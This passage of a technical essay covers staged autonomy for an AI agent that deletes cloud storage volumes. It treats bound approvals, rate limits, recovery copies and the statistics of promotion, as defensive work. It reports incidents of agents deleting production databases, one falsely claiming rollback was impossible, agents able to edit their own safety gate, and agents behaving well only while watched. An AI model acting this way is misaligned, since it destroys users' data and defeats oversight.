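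Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already require something similar for remote payments. The authorisation code is tied to the amount and payee that the payer saw, and changing either makes the code invalid.

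For the volume agent, it could work like this:

1. The agent issues a delete call. The enforcement point stores the call in a fixed format, with the operation, account and volume identifier.
2. The enforcement point builds the prompt from the stored call and the provider's records, including when a server last used the volume and which backups would go with it. The agent's own explanation appears in a separate box marked as unverified.
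3. The engineer answers through a channel that the agent can't write to. Her acceptance includes a digest, a short code computed from the stored call that would change if any detail of the call did.
4. The enforcement point runs the stored call once, before the acceptance expires. A different volume needs a new approval.

The approval should also lapse if the relevant records change, as in EffectMatch, so the enforcement point checks just before the deletion that no server has attached the volume since it was approved.

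None of this ensures that the engineer reads the prompt. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that a person can still approve a harmful action even when the screen describes it truthfully, and they tested their design on simulated approvers and language models, not on people. But it makes a mistaken approval easier to diagnose. If the finance team asks in December for a volume that the agent deleted in October, the log contains the prompt that the engineer accepted. If that prompt listed the volume as the only copy, she missed a warning. If it didn't, the prompt needs fixing, and her other approvals for deleting similar volumes are weak evidence too.

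## Live execution: limits on what an unattended action can do

At the live stage, the volume agent deletes volumes without an engineer's approval. "Live" could mean anything from deleting one throwaway volume a night to deleting every production volume within a minute, so the permission table has to record the limits on what the agent may do alone.

### Six limits

| Limit | Example for the volume agent | Failure it contains |
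|---|---|---|
| Amount per action | One volume per call, up to 500 GB | One very large mistake |
| Number per hour or night | One deletion a night | The same mistake repeated quickly |
| Share of traffic | A tenth of the eligible volumes, with engineers handling the rest | A fault that affects every request of one type |
| Set of targets | The test account only | Harm to systems that matter more |
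| Hours of operation | Weekdays from 10:00 to 16:00 | A failure while nobody is there to notice |
| Recoverability | Engineers can restore a deleted volume for seven days | A mistake that somebody notices late |

A team can raise each limit separately, and a strict setting on one doesn't make up for a loose setting on another. PocketOS lost its production data through a single deletion, so a limit of one deletion a night would not have prevented the loss. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A limit on targets would have prevented the outage, and a quick way to restore the volume would have shortened it.

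When an agent is limited to a tenth of the traffic, software should choose that tenth at random, because the agent may end up with the easy volumes if it picks its own.

The number of deletions per night and the length of the recovery period both affect how many volumes a fault can permanently destroy. If every deletion is wrong, the number lost for good is roughly the number deleted per night multiplied by the difference between the nights before anyone notices and the nights a volume stays restorable. At five deletions a night, with ten nights before discovery and a seven-day recovery period, the loss is 5 × (10 − 7), or about 15 volumes. With a thirty-day recovery period, no volumes are permanently lost.

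The enforcement point has to track how much of each limit has been used. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, proposes a contract for each level of autonomy. The contract lists the permitted tools, the evidence the agent must collect, the checks it can't bypass, the arrangements for rollout and rollback, and budgets for cost, time and risk. The survey notes that a budget guarantees the agent will stop only if its counters never go down. If the volume agent's counter resets whenever the job crashes and restarts, a job that crashes every ten minutes has no nightly limit. The production account also needs its own limit, because the scheduler and the engineers in chat could each stay within their limits and together delete twice as much as anyone intended.

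### From one test volume a night to production

The team might raise the limits as follows. "Restorable for" is how long an engineer can bring a deleted volume back.

| Step | Target | Maximum deletions | When | Restorable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Test account | 1 a night | Night | 7 days |
| 1 | Test account | 20 a night | Night | 7 days |
| 2 | Production | 1 a day | Working hours | 100 days |
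| 3 | Production | 5 a day | Working hours | 100 days |
| 4 | Production | 5 a night | Night | 100 days |

Each step loosens one limit, so that if something goes wrong the team has a good idea why. Step 2 loosens the limit on the target and tightens the other three. The number of clean runs each step requires is a separate calculation.

Starting live execution exposes faults in the machinery. The counter may not work, or a deleted volume may not be restorable. An engineer should test recovery by restoring a deleted volume during the first week.

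Step 1 exposes problems that appear only in bulk. A long list can go out of date while the agent works through it, and a slow provider can cause retries. Up to 140 deleted volumes may also be held for their seven days at once. On Amazon's cloud, these still count towards the customer's quota, according to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*, so a large clean-up could stop engineers from creating new volumes.

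Step 2 exposes bad judgements about data that people need. The production triple must already have completed its own shadow runs and approvals, because the record from the test account doesn't carry over. The team also moves the scheduler's job to the daytime, so that someone is available if an owner reports a missing volume.

Rare mistakes show up in Step 3. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent that fails in only 0.5% of its actions will average five failures in a thousand unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. By this stage the team should expect wrong deletions and rely on being able to reverse them.

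Nobody is watching in step 4, so it exposes faults in the alarms. One such fault would be easy to introduce on AWS, which sends its "deleteVolume" event only when a volume leaves the Recycle Bin for good. An alarm based on that event would go off after 100 days, when the volume could no longer be recovered.

### Recovery copies

The simplest protection is a copy made before the action runs. For Amazon's storage volumes, this used to be the only protection. In *How do I restore my deleted Amazon EBS volume or snapshot?*, AWS told customers that they couldn't restore a deleted volume and advised them to take snapshots. In November 2025, AWS began to let customers keep deleted volumes for a period they choose (*Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes*, 2025). A restored volume is available immediately, with its labels, permissions and encryption intact.

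This protection depends on settings that aren't part of the delete call. AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* explains that customers must create retention rules in each region they want to protect, and that a rule can be limited to volumes with certain labels. The same call can therefore be reversible for one volume but permanent for another that lacks the label. The enforcement point should confirm that a rule covers the volume before forwarding the call.

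The agent must not have access to the credential that can empty the bin or delete the snapshots, or one mistaken run could destroy both the volume and its copy. The agent's own reports of what is recoverable are also unreliable. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes an agent on the coding platform Replit that wiped a live database in July 2025, during a declared freeze on changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent reported that rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

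### Request keys

If the connection drops after an agent requests a snapshot but before the reply arrives, the agent can't tell whether the provider took it. Asking again may create a second snapshot. That costs a little money, but a second payment to a supplier is worse. Some deletions have the same problem. Repeating "delete the oldest unused volume" removes another volume, while repeating "delete volume 17" does no further harm.

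A request key, which engineers usually call an idempotency key, prevents this:

1. The enforcement point gives the intended action a unique key before the first attempt.
2. It sends the key with the request.
3. The provider carries out the action and stores the result under that key. The reply gets lost.
4. The enforcement point retries with the same key. The provider finds the stored result and returns it without acting again.

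The agent shouldn't create the key itself, because a model may reword the request and attach a new key when it retries. EffectMatch, the effect-checking system by Zhang and colleagues, marks a permission as used before the action starts, so a retry after a crash needs a new permission. When the researchers removed this protection, a replayed request caused a duplicate effect in all 20 runs, whereas EffectMatch refused all 20 replayed requests with the protection in place.

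### Checking the state before the action

Permission at the live stage can go out of date, just as an engineer's approval can. For example, a server might attach a volume while the volume's deletion is waiting in a queue.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 by itself. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires a senior reviewer. The paper's controller keeps a list of every fact and rule that the approval depended on. When one of them changes, the permission lapses and the controller decides again. It also checks immediately before the payment, and no new information may enter between this check and the payment. Changing the estimate back to $4,800 doesn't restore the old permission, because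 somebody evidently had a reason to revise it.

The researchers replayed 42 scripted cases. In 15, something invalidated the approval after the agent had received it. The controller held the action in 14 of these cases. In the other, the action had already taken effect, so the controller triggered a second action to compensate. The comparison system caught none of the 15, but the researchers had designed it not to recheck approvals. The replay therefore shows that the mechanism works as specified, but not how often approvals go out of date in a real insurance office.

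### Checking the result before saving it

A correct request in an unchanged account can still have an unwanted effect, such as the hidden notification in Zhang and colleagues' invoice example. Their protocol, the Effect Commit Contract, requires the application to list in advance the changes it will accept. EffectMatch saves a result only if it has observed every change and the changes match that list exactly.

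The largest test used 206 simulated tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. The researchers ran each task correctly, then with a write left out, then with a write duplicated. They ran each version three times.

| Safeguard | Correct runs saved, of 618 | Wrong results saved after an omitted write | Wrong results saved after a duplicated write |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 618 | 354 | 138 |
| Discard everything if a tool reports an error | 597 | 138 | 138 |
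| EffectMatch | 618 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row is a common precaution, but it discarded 21 correct results because the agent had met an error and recovered from it. It also saved hundreds of wrong results that had produced no error.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the list of accepted changes in this test came from an earlier correct run, so EffectMatch already had the correct answers. A smaller test of 12 tasks is more convincing because the researchers worked out the accepted changes from the request and the business rules before anything ran. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 wrong results. When the researchers switched off the comparison, all 117 wrong results went through.

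The researchers also tested EffectMatch with live agents, in 108 runs across six tasks. The agents got every task right with or without EffectMatch, so these runs can only show whether the check gets in the way. At first it did in three of the 54 runs with EffectMatch, which failed to save a correct result until the researchers changed how a run ends and repeated them. The check added about a millisecond to a typical simulated task.

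Another experiment shows why a better reviewer can't replace checking the results. The researchers built 38 pairs of cases with identical requests, but one case in each pair had a hidden harmful effect. A reviewer who sees only the request must treat both cases alike, so letting the harmless one through means letting the harmful one through too. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, let 8 pairs through and held back 30. Checking the results correctly distinguished the harmful case from the harmless one in all 38 pairs.

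The volume agent can use only part of this, because EffectMatch can't hold back a cloud deletion and has to read the state afterwards. In a test on GitHub, it detected all 40 altered titles and blocked the next step, but the titles stayed altered. With a recycle bin, software can compare the inventory before and after each deletion while the volume is still in the bin, and restore the volume if anything else has disappeared.

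The accepted result is easy to describe for this agent because one named volume moves to the bin and nothing else changes. For a job like "sort out our storage", describing the accepted result could take as long as doing the work.

### Actions that no record should make unattended

Taneja and Weber's gate gives each of its 33 action classes a severity rank. The 13 classes ranked 75 or higher can never become unattended, and no setting in the product changes that. They are:

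- running code straight from the internet, reading credentials, and destructive commands
- changing secrets or access rights
- releasing software, changing the automated build system, and triggering its jobs
- changing webhooks, which send data to other systems automatically
- deleting a code repository, merging into a protected branch, and changing a branch's protection
- irreversible clicks in a user interface.

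Their reason is that "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable". A thousand correct deletions are evidence that the next one will probably be correct too, but if it is wrong, the data still can't be recovered.

I find this convincing for the last copy of a customer's records, but it doesn't explain the whole list. A team can usually roll back a software release or turn a branch's protection back on. Some of these classes probably belong on the list because they change the controls themselves. An agent that can alter access rights can give itself permissions it was denied. The UT Austin slides sort actions by consequence, with similar results. In their scheme, releases and emails need a person's approval of the exact action, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure.

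The rule also depends on correct classification. The three-step downloads that the gate missed counted as ordinary shell commands, which can gain permission to run unattended.

The rule is too broad for the running example. A volume deletion would presumably count as destructive in any account, so the agent could never work unattended, even on throwaway test data. Whether a deletion is recoverable depends on the target and on what copies exist, and neither can be determined from the command.

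### The objection from human error and delay

People also make irreversible mistakes. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown, so requiring human approval for an action may protect less than it seems to. Waiting for approval can also do harm. If an agent discovers at three in the morning that a credential has leaked, it has to wake somebody up, because changing secrets is on the list of 13, and the thief can keep using the credential in the meantime.

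Human error isn't a strong enough reason to let the agent act alone, because it doesn't show that the agent would make fewer mistakes. An agent can also repeat one misjudgement across twenty accounts much faster than an engineer working by hand. The harm from delay is a stronger argument for letting it act alone, since waiting can sometimes cause damage that can't be undone.

The team can often avoid the choice by redesigning the action. The agent suspends the leaked credential, and a person decides in the morning whether to destroy it. An email waits ten minutes in an outbox. The volume agent first disables a volume by moving it to the bin, and permanent deletion comes later. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works the same way.

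Redesigning actions to be reversible doesn't prevent every permanent loss. If a payment service depended on a suspended credential, restoring the credential doesn't recover the sales lost overnight. The bin also permanently deletes any volume that nobody restores before its timer expires, without anyone having approved the deletion. That is acceptable only if somebody would have missed the volume before then. A hundred days is long enough for data that the finance team uses every quarter, but not for the archive that auditors open once a year. A person should still approve the final deletion of volumes with no other copy.

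The waiting period costs money too, because AWS charges the normal price for volumes in the bin. If an unused volume costs $40 a month, keeping it for 100 days costs about $130. That is a drawback for an agent meant to save on storage, but a small one compared with losing a customer's records.

### How far real operations have gone

Two surveys from 2026 looked for published evidence of agents doing this kind of work. Bilal and colleagues, who searched up to 28 August, found 28 records that directly evaluated language models in network or IT operations. Only 13 were operational systems, and the rest were benchmarks, frameworks and safety evaluations. Of the 13, one was a read-only assistant, seven were analysts that used tools to diagnose problems, and five could propose or make limited changes. Four of those five carried out changes, mostly in test environments. None showed broad unattended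 control, and none tested the complete chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, rated 22 systems by what they had done in evaluations, ignoring what their designers intended. Fourteen gave advice, and six investigated problems without changing anything. The remaining two could act alone within fixed limits:

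- Nissist carries out steps from troubleshooting guides when it has a tool for them and leaves the rest to engineers. Its evidence is a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, with no analysis of rollback.
- STRATUS can undo its own repairs. Its developers tested it on interactive benchmarks, and its safety guarantee holds only if nothing else changes the system at the same time and every undo works faithfully.

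Neither has been tested in a controlled comparison in production. Narya, which predates language-model agents, is the only system in the survey that has. It predicts failures and takes preventive action on virtual machines, and its developers measured the results over fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues think the evidence is strong because Narya can do so few things.

The surveys probably overlap, so their counts shouldn't be added. They also cover only what people have published, and Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that some companies run such systems without describing them. PocketOS's agent had far more freedom than anything in either survey, and the public learned of it only because the agent deleted a database. Unattended agents are therefore probably more common than the surveys show, but the published evidence of their safety covers little beyond narrow, reversible actions.

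## How much evidence should justify advancing a stage

Suppose engineers have checked 59 deletions that the volume agent proposed in production, and all 59 were correct. The agent may be reliable, or it may make mistakes fairly often and have avoided them by luck. The smaller a team wants the chance of such luck to be, the more correct proposals in a row it should require.

### The zero-failure bound

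If an agent gets each deletion wrong with probability e, and one result doesn't affect the next, the probability of N correct deletions in a row is (1 − e)<sup>N</sup>. For an agent that fails 5% of the time, the probability of 59 correct deletions in a row is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 4.8%. A team that gives each agent one try, and promotes only those that get all 59 right, will promote fewer than one in twenty agents that fail this often. In statistical terms, 59 correct deletions in a row exclude a 5% failure rate at 95% confidence.

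To find N for another failure rate, set (1 − e)<sup>N</sup> equal to 0.05 and solve:

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e), rounded up

Taneja and Weber use this formula to propose a threshold for each of the 20 action classes that can ever run unattended in their scheme.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs needed | Where Taneja and Weber would use it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Reading files, editing documentation and tests |
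| 5% | 59 | Ordinary shell commands |
| 2% | 149 | Changing business logic or dependencies, merging code |
| 0.5% | 598 | No class; an option for stricter operators |

The answer is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so excluding a rate half as high takes about twice as many runs.

Taneja and Weber describe a flat threshold of ten clean approvals as common, and their own product still ships with it. At 95% confidence, ten clean runs exclude only failure rates above 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or 25.9%, so they can't distinguish an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails. The 25.9% is an upper limit on the failure rate, and lower rates fit the record better. If every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of a failure on the eleventh run would be 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

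The 95% is the chance that the test stops a bad agent. The chance that a promoted agent is good also depends on how many of the candidates are bad. Suppose bad candidates fail 5% of the time and good ones fail 0.5% of the time. The bad ones pass a 59-run test 4.8% of the time and the good ones 74% of the time. If half the candidates are bad, about 6% of the promoted agents will be bad. If nine in ten are bad, 37% will be. Dry runs and shadow runs remove bad agents before the final test, which makes passing it a more reliable sign that an agent is good.

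### Setting the failure rate from the cost of a failure

The bound treats every failure alike, so the team has to account for severity when it chooses e, the tolerable failure rate. Suppose the agent deletes 200 volumes a quarter and the team can accept an average loss of $1,000 a quarter from its mistakes. That is $5 per deletion, so e is $5 divided by the cost of one wrong deletion.

| Cost of a wrong deletion | Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time at 200 deletions a quarter |
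|---|---|---|---|
| $50, to recreate test data | 10% | 29 | Two weeks |
| $1,000, for recovery work | 0.5% | 598 | Nine months |
| $50,000, for lost customer records | 0.01% | 29,956 | 37 years |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends that the team first decide what increase in failures would make the promotion unacceptable, then estimate how many observations it needs to detect that increase. For rare and serious failures, the agent may never produce enough observations. In that case, Jarmak concludes, the local record can't justify giving the action more autonomy, even if every run so far has been clean.

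The averages in the table can also mislead. A company that could survive a $1,000 loss every quarter might not survive a single loss of $50,000, so it should choose a lower rate than the calculation gives.

### What published promotion rules can exclude

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes four tiers for agents that work in a delivery pipeline, the automated sequence that tests and deploys new code. An agent that only gives advice moves to the approval tier after 85% accuracy over 30 decisions. It may act alone within narrow limits after 90% agreement with its approvers over 50 actions. It may act fully on its own, with continuous audit and a kill switch, after 100 deployments with 95% success and no policy violations.

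These rules tolerate some failures, so the calculation uses the chance of passing rather than the chance of no failures. It finds the failure rate at which the chance of passing drops to 5%. The table applies this calculation to the three rules and to a window of 50 actions, the size used earlier to illustrate the promotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice*.

| Rule | Worst record that passes | Highest failure rate it leaves open |
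|---|---|---|
| Ten clean approvals | 0 wrong in 10 | 25.9% |
| Baqar and colleagues, advice to approval | 4 wrong in 30 | 28.0% |
| Baqar and colleagues, approval to narrow autonomy | 5 wrong in 50 | 19.9% |
| Baqar and colleagues, narrow to full autonomy | 5 wrong in 100 | 10.2% |
| Window of 50 with at most 3% corrected | 1 wrong in 50 | 9.1% |
| Window of 50 with no corrections | 0 wrong in 50 | 5.8% |

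The 28% matters little, because a person still approves every action at the next tier. The 10.2% is harder to accept, because the agent then deploys software without approval, although the ban on policy violations is tighter and excludes a violation rate above 3.0%. For the window of 50, the 3% limit is less strict than it sounds, because a record that just meets it is compatible with a true failure rate three times as high.

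Baqar and colleagues also report a case study in which they advanced agents on a fixed schedule, with two weeks of advice, two of approval and four of narrow autonomy. They describe the results as representative and anonymised or simulated, so the case study provides little evidence about whether the percentages are right.

A success rate is weaker evidence without the number of actions behind it. Jarmak discusses a proposal to promote an agent once roughly 95% of its actions are approved without changes, and traces it to a practitioner's article that gives no measurements to support that figure. Nine correct actions out of ten and ninety out of a hundred are both 90%, but the smaller record leaves open a failure rate as high as 39%, compared with 16% for the larger one.

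### What the bound leaves out

The formula assumes independent runs. Suppose the 59 deletions came from six batches, each containing about ten nearly identical volumes that one script created. If the agent judges the first volume in a batch correctly, it will almost certainly judge the rest correctly. The record then contains about six separate decisions, and six clean decisions exclude only rates above 39%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the same warning about test cases from a single user session and recommends sampling whole sessions instead of individual cases.

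When test results are correlated, a perfect record can be less reassuring than an imperfect one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that observed failures can, in some cases, allow confidence in a system to keep growing. One possible reason is that a team could also get a perfect record by testing almost the same case repeatedly.

The formula also assumes each verdict is correct. A tired engineer may pass a bad deletion, and an automatic scorer may rate actions too highly. Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns in which an agent proposed ten changes to itself and a scorer overrated them. With the largest error tested, a rule that accepted the scorer's ratings without correction let through at least one harmful change in 2,997 campaigns. A rule that first measured the scorer's error on separate samples let through none. With 5,000 samples for each measurement,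 this stricter rule also rejected about a third of the useful changes. The experiment involved no real agent, but the lesson applies to any team that relies only on a model to judge whether its runs are clean.

Applying the test to many triples increases the work and the number of mistaken promotions. The company with 60 triples would need 60 × 59 = 3,540 clean runs to exclude a 5% failure rate for each. At 600 actions a month, that would take about six months if traffic were spread evenly, and longer because it isn't. Each triple would still carry a 5% risk of a mistaken promotion. To hold the risk at 5% for the whole table, the team has to divide the 5% by 60, which raises the requirement to 139 runs per triple, or 8,340 in total.

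Even a failure rate of 0.5% makes at least one failure in 1,000 unattended actions almost certain. If the team wants a 95% chance of no failure in those 1,000 actions, it needs to rule out any rate above about 0.005%, which takes roughly 58,400 runs without a failure.

### Restarting the count after a failure

The zero-failure test can reject good agents. An agent that fails only 0.5% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs, and refusing it forever would be a waste. Taneja and Weber's gate resets the counter to zero after a failure, so the agent can still advance if it completes a new unbroken series of successful runs.

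This rule is less strict than it seems. The agent loses all its credit after a failure, but the failure is also discarded, and the agent can try as often as it likes. Any agent that can succeed at all will eventually produce 59 clean runs in a row. If p = 1 − e is the chance of a clean run, the average number of reviewed actions needed to get N clean runs in a row is (1 − p<sup>N</sup>) / ((1 − p)p<sup>N</sup>).

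| True failure rate | Chance of passing a single attempt at 59 runs | Average reviews before promotion, with unlimited restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 69 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 392 |
| 10% | 0.2% | About 5,000 |
| 20% | 0.0002% | About 2.6 million |

The 95% confidence therefore no longer holds. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of promotion on its first attempt and a 39% chance over ten, and it will eventually be promoted if nobody stops it from trying again. Ten attempts take only about 190 reviews, because most end early. The rule still keeps out very bad agents, because nobody will review 2.6 million deletions to promote one. But it is weak against the moderately bad agents that the 59 runs were supposed to exclude.

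A good agent is promoted after about 69 reviews. The 392 reviews that Taneja and Weber present as the requirement, and worry operators will find too many, apply to an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time, which should not be promoted at all. For agents worth promoting, review fatigue is therefore a smaller problem than their figures suggest, but the rule also protects less than its 95% implies.

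Restarting makes more sense when somebody has repaired the fault, as engineers who test safety-critical software usually must. *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines a proposal to treat the repaired program as completely new and make it pass the original test again. The proposal is meant to be conservative because it gives no credit for the earlier failure-free work, but it also ignores the earlier failure, which is fair only if the repair worked. With a language-model agent, the repair may be one more sentence in the prompt, and nobody can tell by reading it whether the agent will stop making the mistake. If nobody changed anything, the earlier failure is still just as relevant.

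### Second chances that keep the guarantee

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts and require more clean runs in each. With three attempts, each is allowed a third of the 5% chance of wrongly advancing an agent, which raises the requirement from 59 clean runs to 80. An agent that fails 5% of the time then has at most a 5% chance of advancing over all three attempts, while one that fails 0.5% of the time has a 96% chance. This assumes that somebody enforces the limit and doesn't allow three more attempts when the agent is renamed or the workflow is registered again.

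Lonkar's framework allows unlimited attempts by giving each one a smaller share of the permitted error. The shares shrink with the square of the attempt number, so they add up to a fixed total however long the series runs. If the whole 5% goes to a zero-failure test of this kind, the first attempt requires 69 clean runs, the second 96, the third 111 and the tenth 158. The requirement grows slowly enough that a good agent can recover from bad luck. Under the framework, the attempt number never resets, even after a rejection, a rollback or a change in how the agent generates proposals. Each attempt must also use fresh cases, because an agent tuned on the old ones may pass them without having improved.

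A sequential test keeps one running score and has no separate attempts. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method in the 1940s. The team chooses a failure rate it would welcome, say 0.5%, and one it wants to refuse, say 5%. Each run then changes the score according to how much better one rate explains the result than the other. With a risk of about 5% for each kind of mistake, this works out roughly as follows:

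- A clean run adds 1 point.
- A failure subtracts 50 points.
- At 64 points the team promotes the agent.
- At −64 points the team refuses it.

An agent with no failures needs 64 runs to advance, and one with a single failure needs 114 clean runs. Two failures in the first three dozen runs end the test. The team can check the score after every run without weakening the guarantee, which isn't true of a test designed for a fixed number of runs. The test assumes a constant failure rate and independent runs. It also gives no firm guarantee about an agent whose failure rate is between the two rates, such as 2%, and reaching a decision on that agent may take the longest.

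A Bayesian approach uses every result to estimate the probability that the failure rate is low. Suppose the team starts by treating all rates as equally likely and promotes the agent once the probability of a rate below 5% reaches 95%. That takes 58 runs if none fail, 92 if one does and 123 if two do. Compared with restarting the count after each failure, this requires fewer additional runs when an agent fails late and more when it fails early. An agent that first fails on run 50 needs 42 more clean runs instead of 59, while one that fails on its first run needs 91.

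With such a record, an agent that fails 10% of the time has less than a 1% chance of ever being promoted, because its failures accumulate. One that fails almost exactly 5% of the time can still be promoted by luck if the team checks after every run. The result also depends on the starting assumption, especially when there are few runs. Taneja and Weber considered a record like this but kept the reset, partly because an auditor can verify a simple count by replaying the log.

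### Pooling similar triples

Pooling evidence from several triples reduces the number of runs needed. If the company sorted its 60 triples into six groups of ten and ran 59 runs per group, it would need 354 runs instead of the 3,540 needed to test each triple separately.

The result then applies to the group's average. Suppose the volume agent never fails for nine of the ten triples in a group but fails 30% of the time for the tenth, perhaps because that account labels its volumes differently. If each triple contributes six runs, the chance of a clean record is 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 12%. With that record, the team would correctly conclude that the average failure rate is below 5%, but it would also promote the triple that fails 30% of the time. Requiring some clean runs from every triple would help, but six are far too few to rule out a failure rate this high.

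*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a more careful way to reuse evidence from another context, developed for self-driving vehicles. The assessor states how confident she is that the new context is no harder than the old one. In the worked example, that confidence is 0.9, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9% of the new context and 14% of the old. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new context and none in the old, her confidence that the vehicle meets its target is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raises it only to about 0.899, and adding more barely changes it, because her initial assumptions limit how much the old evidence can contribute. Further evidence from the new context helps much more.

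For the volume agent, production evidence could reasonably count towards a staging account that has the same types of volume and less valuable data. Counting staging evidence towards production is hard to defend, because production may contain harder cases. The team should decide which triples to pool before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pool whichever ones make the record look clean.

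### What testing alone can't establish

Showing that a failure rate is very low would take impractically long. At five deletions a night, the volume agent would need to run for about 1,640 years without a failure to rule out a rate of one in a million.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run without failure for a time t<sub>0</sub>, judged by an observer with no earlier opinion about its reliability. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t). A program that has worked perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of working for another 1,000. Civil aircraft were required to have fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failures an hour. For even a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first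 need to see a billion hours of perfect operation, which is over 100,000 years.

A cleverer test can't get around this, because the record doesn't contain enough information. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who wants to conclude that the typical time to failure is a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe it before she starts.

Progress slows as a program improves, because frequent faults appear early and the ones that remain are rare. In one command and control system, engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. An agent's record probably improves in a similar way. The team soon corrects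 the mistakes that the agent makes every week, but a mistake that occurs only when quarter-end volume, a missing snapshot and a renamed account coincide may not appear for years.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, includes an annex on demonstrating reliability from counts of failure-free demands or hours. The standard also acknowledges that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

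The formula does support small steps. After 190 clean deletions, if each counts as one unit of time, the volume agent has a 95% chance of getting the next ten right but only a 50% chance for the next 190. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related method for self-driving vehicles called confidence bootstrapping. Operators expand deployment in stages, and each stage depends on a cautious estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period. A team can use the same idea to decide how far to raise the agent's nightly limit, but 190 clean runs don't justify 10,000 unattended ones.

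### Evidence of other kinds

Since a clean record can't establish a very low failure rate, any confidence beyond that has to come from somewhere else.

In adversarial tests, engineers deliberately create cases where the agent might fail. Suppose one volume in a thousand is attached only at the end of a quarter, and the agent wrongly deletes 30% of such volumes. A team that waits for ordinary traffic needs about 10,000 deletions for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. Engineers who create quarter-end volumes need only nine for the same chance. They can also test the agent with hidden instructions in a volume's description or stale data from a provider. These tests don't give an overall failure rate, because engineers chose the cases and nobody knows how often they occur in ordinary traffic. The tests also miss dangers that nobody thought of, and the agent may recognise them as tests.

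Proofs are more useful for the enforcement point than for the agent. Engineers may be able to prove that the enforcement point's rules never let a deletion through without a snapshot, whatever the model produces. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends the same division for vehicles, pairing the machine-learning system with a simpler safety subsystem that can prevent accidents and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Before testing, engineers can justify more confidence in this subsystem than in the learned system.

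Littlewood and Strigini cautioned that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from reality. Taneja and Weber's gate illustrates the second problem. It runs on the same machine as the agent, and they acknowledge that an agent with shell access could edit the configuration that installs it. A proof therefore has to cover the whole route to the provider as well as the gate's rules.

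Making mistakes recoverable can greatly reduce the evidence a team needs, even though it doesn't make them less likely. If a tested recycle bin cuts the cost of a wrong production deletion from $50,000 to $1,000, the tolerable failure rate in the earlier example rises from 0.01% to 0.5%, and the team needs 598 clean runs instead of 29,956. For most teams, a week spent on reliable recovery will achieve more than decades of clean runs, as long as somebody would notice a volume is missing before the bin permanently deletes it.

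A good development history and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either does alone, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that the improvement isn't dramatic in their analysis. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) is somewhat more hopeful. It obtains useful claims from limited prior knowledge while assuming the worst about everything else. Both approaches require the team to write down what it believed before the test and why.

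### Good conduct on probation

Every calculation so far assumes that the agent behaves the same way after promotion as before. But an agent that wanted more freedom would have a reason to behave well until it was promoted. If a trustworthy agent and a scheming one would both produce only clean runs before promotion, 598,000 runs would not distinguish them any better than 598.

Even without an elaborate plan, an agent may behave differently when its inputs suggest that a person is watching, as models in the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research sometimes did. Its failure rate at the approval stage then differs from its rate at the live stage, and the team has measured only the approval-stage rate.

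Economists have studied a similar problem between people. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are each unsure of the other's intentions. They decide together how much is at stake and separately whether to cooperate or betray. Under certain conditions, they start with low stakes and raise them over time. According to a research project summary on Grantome, this can help because a partner with no interest in long-term cooperation may cheat early, while little is at stake. The summary gives the example of arms reductions, which countries usually agree to in phases rather than making one huge cut on trust.

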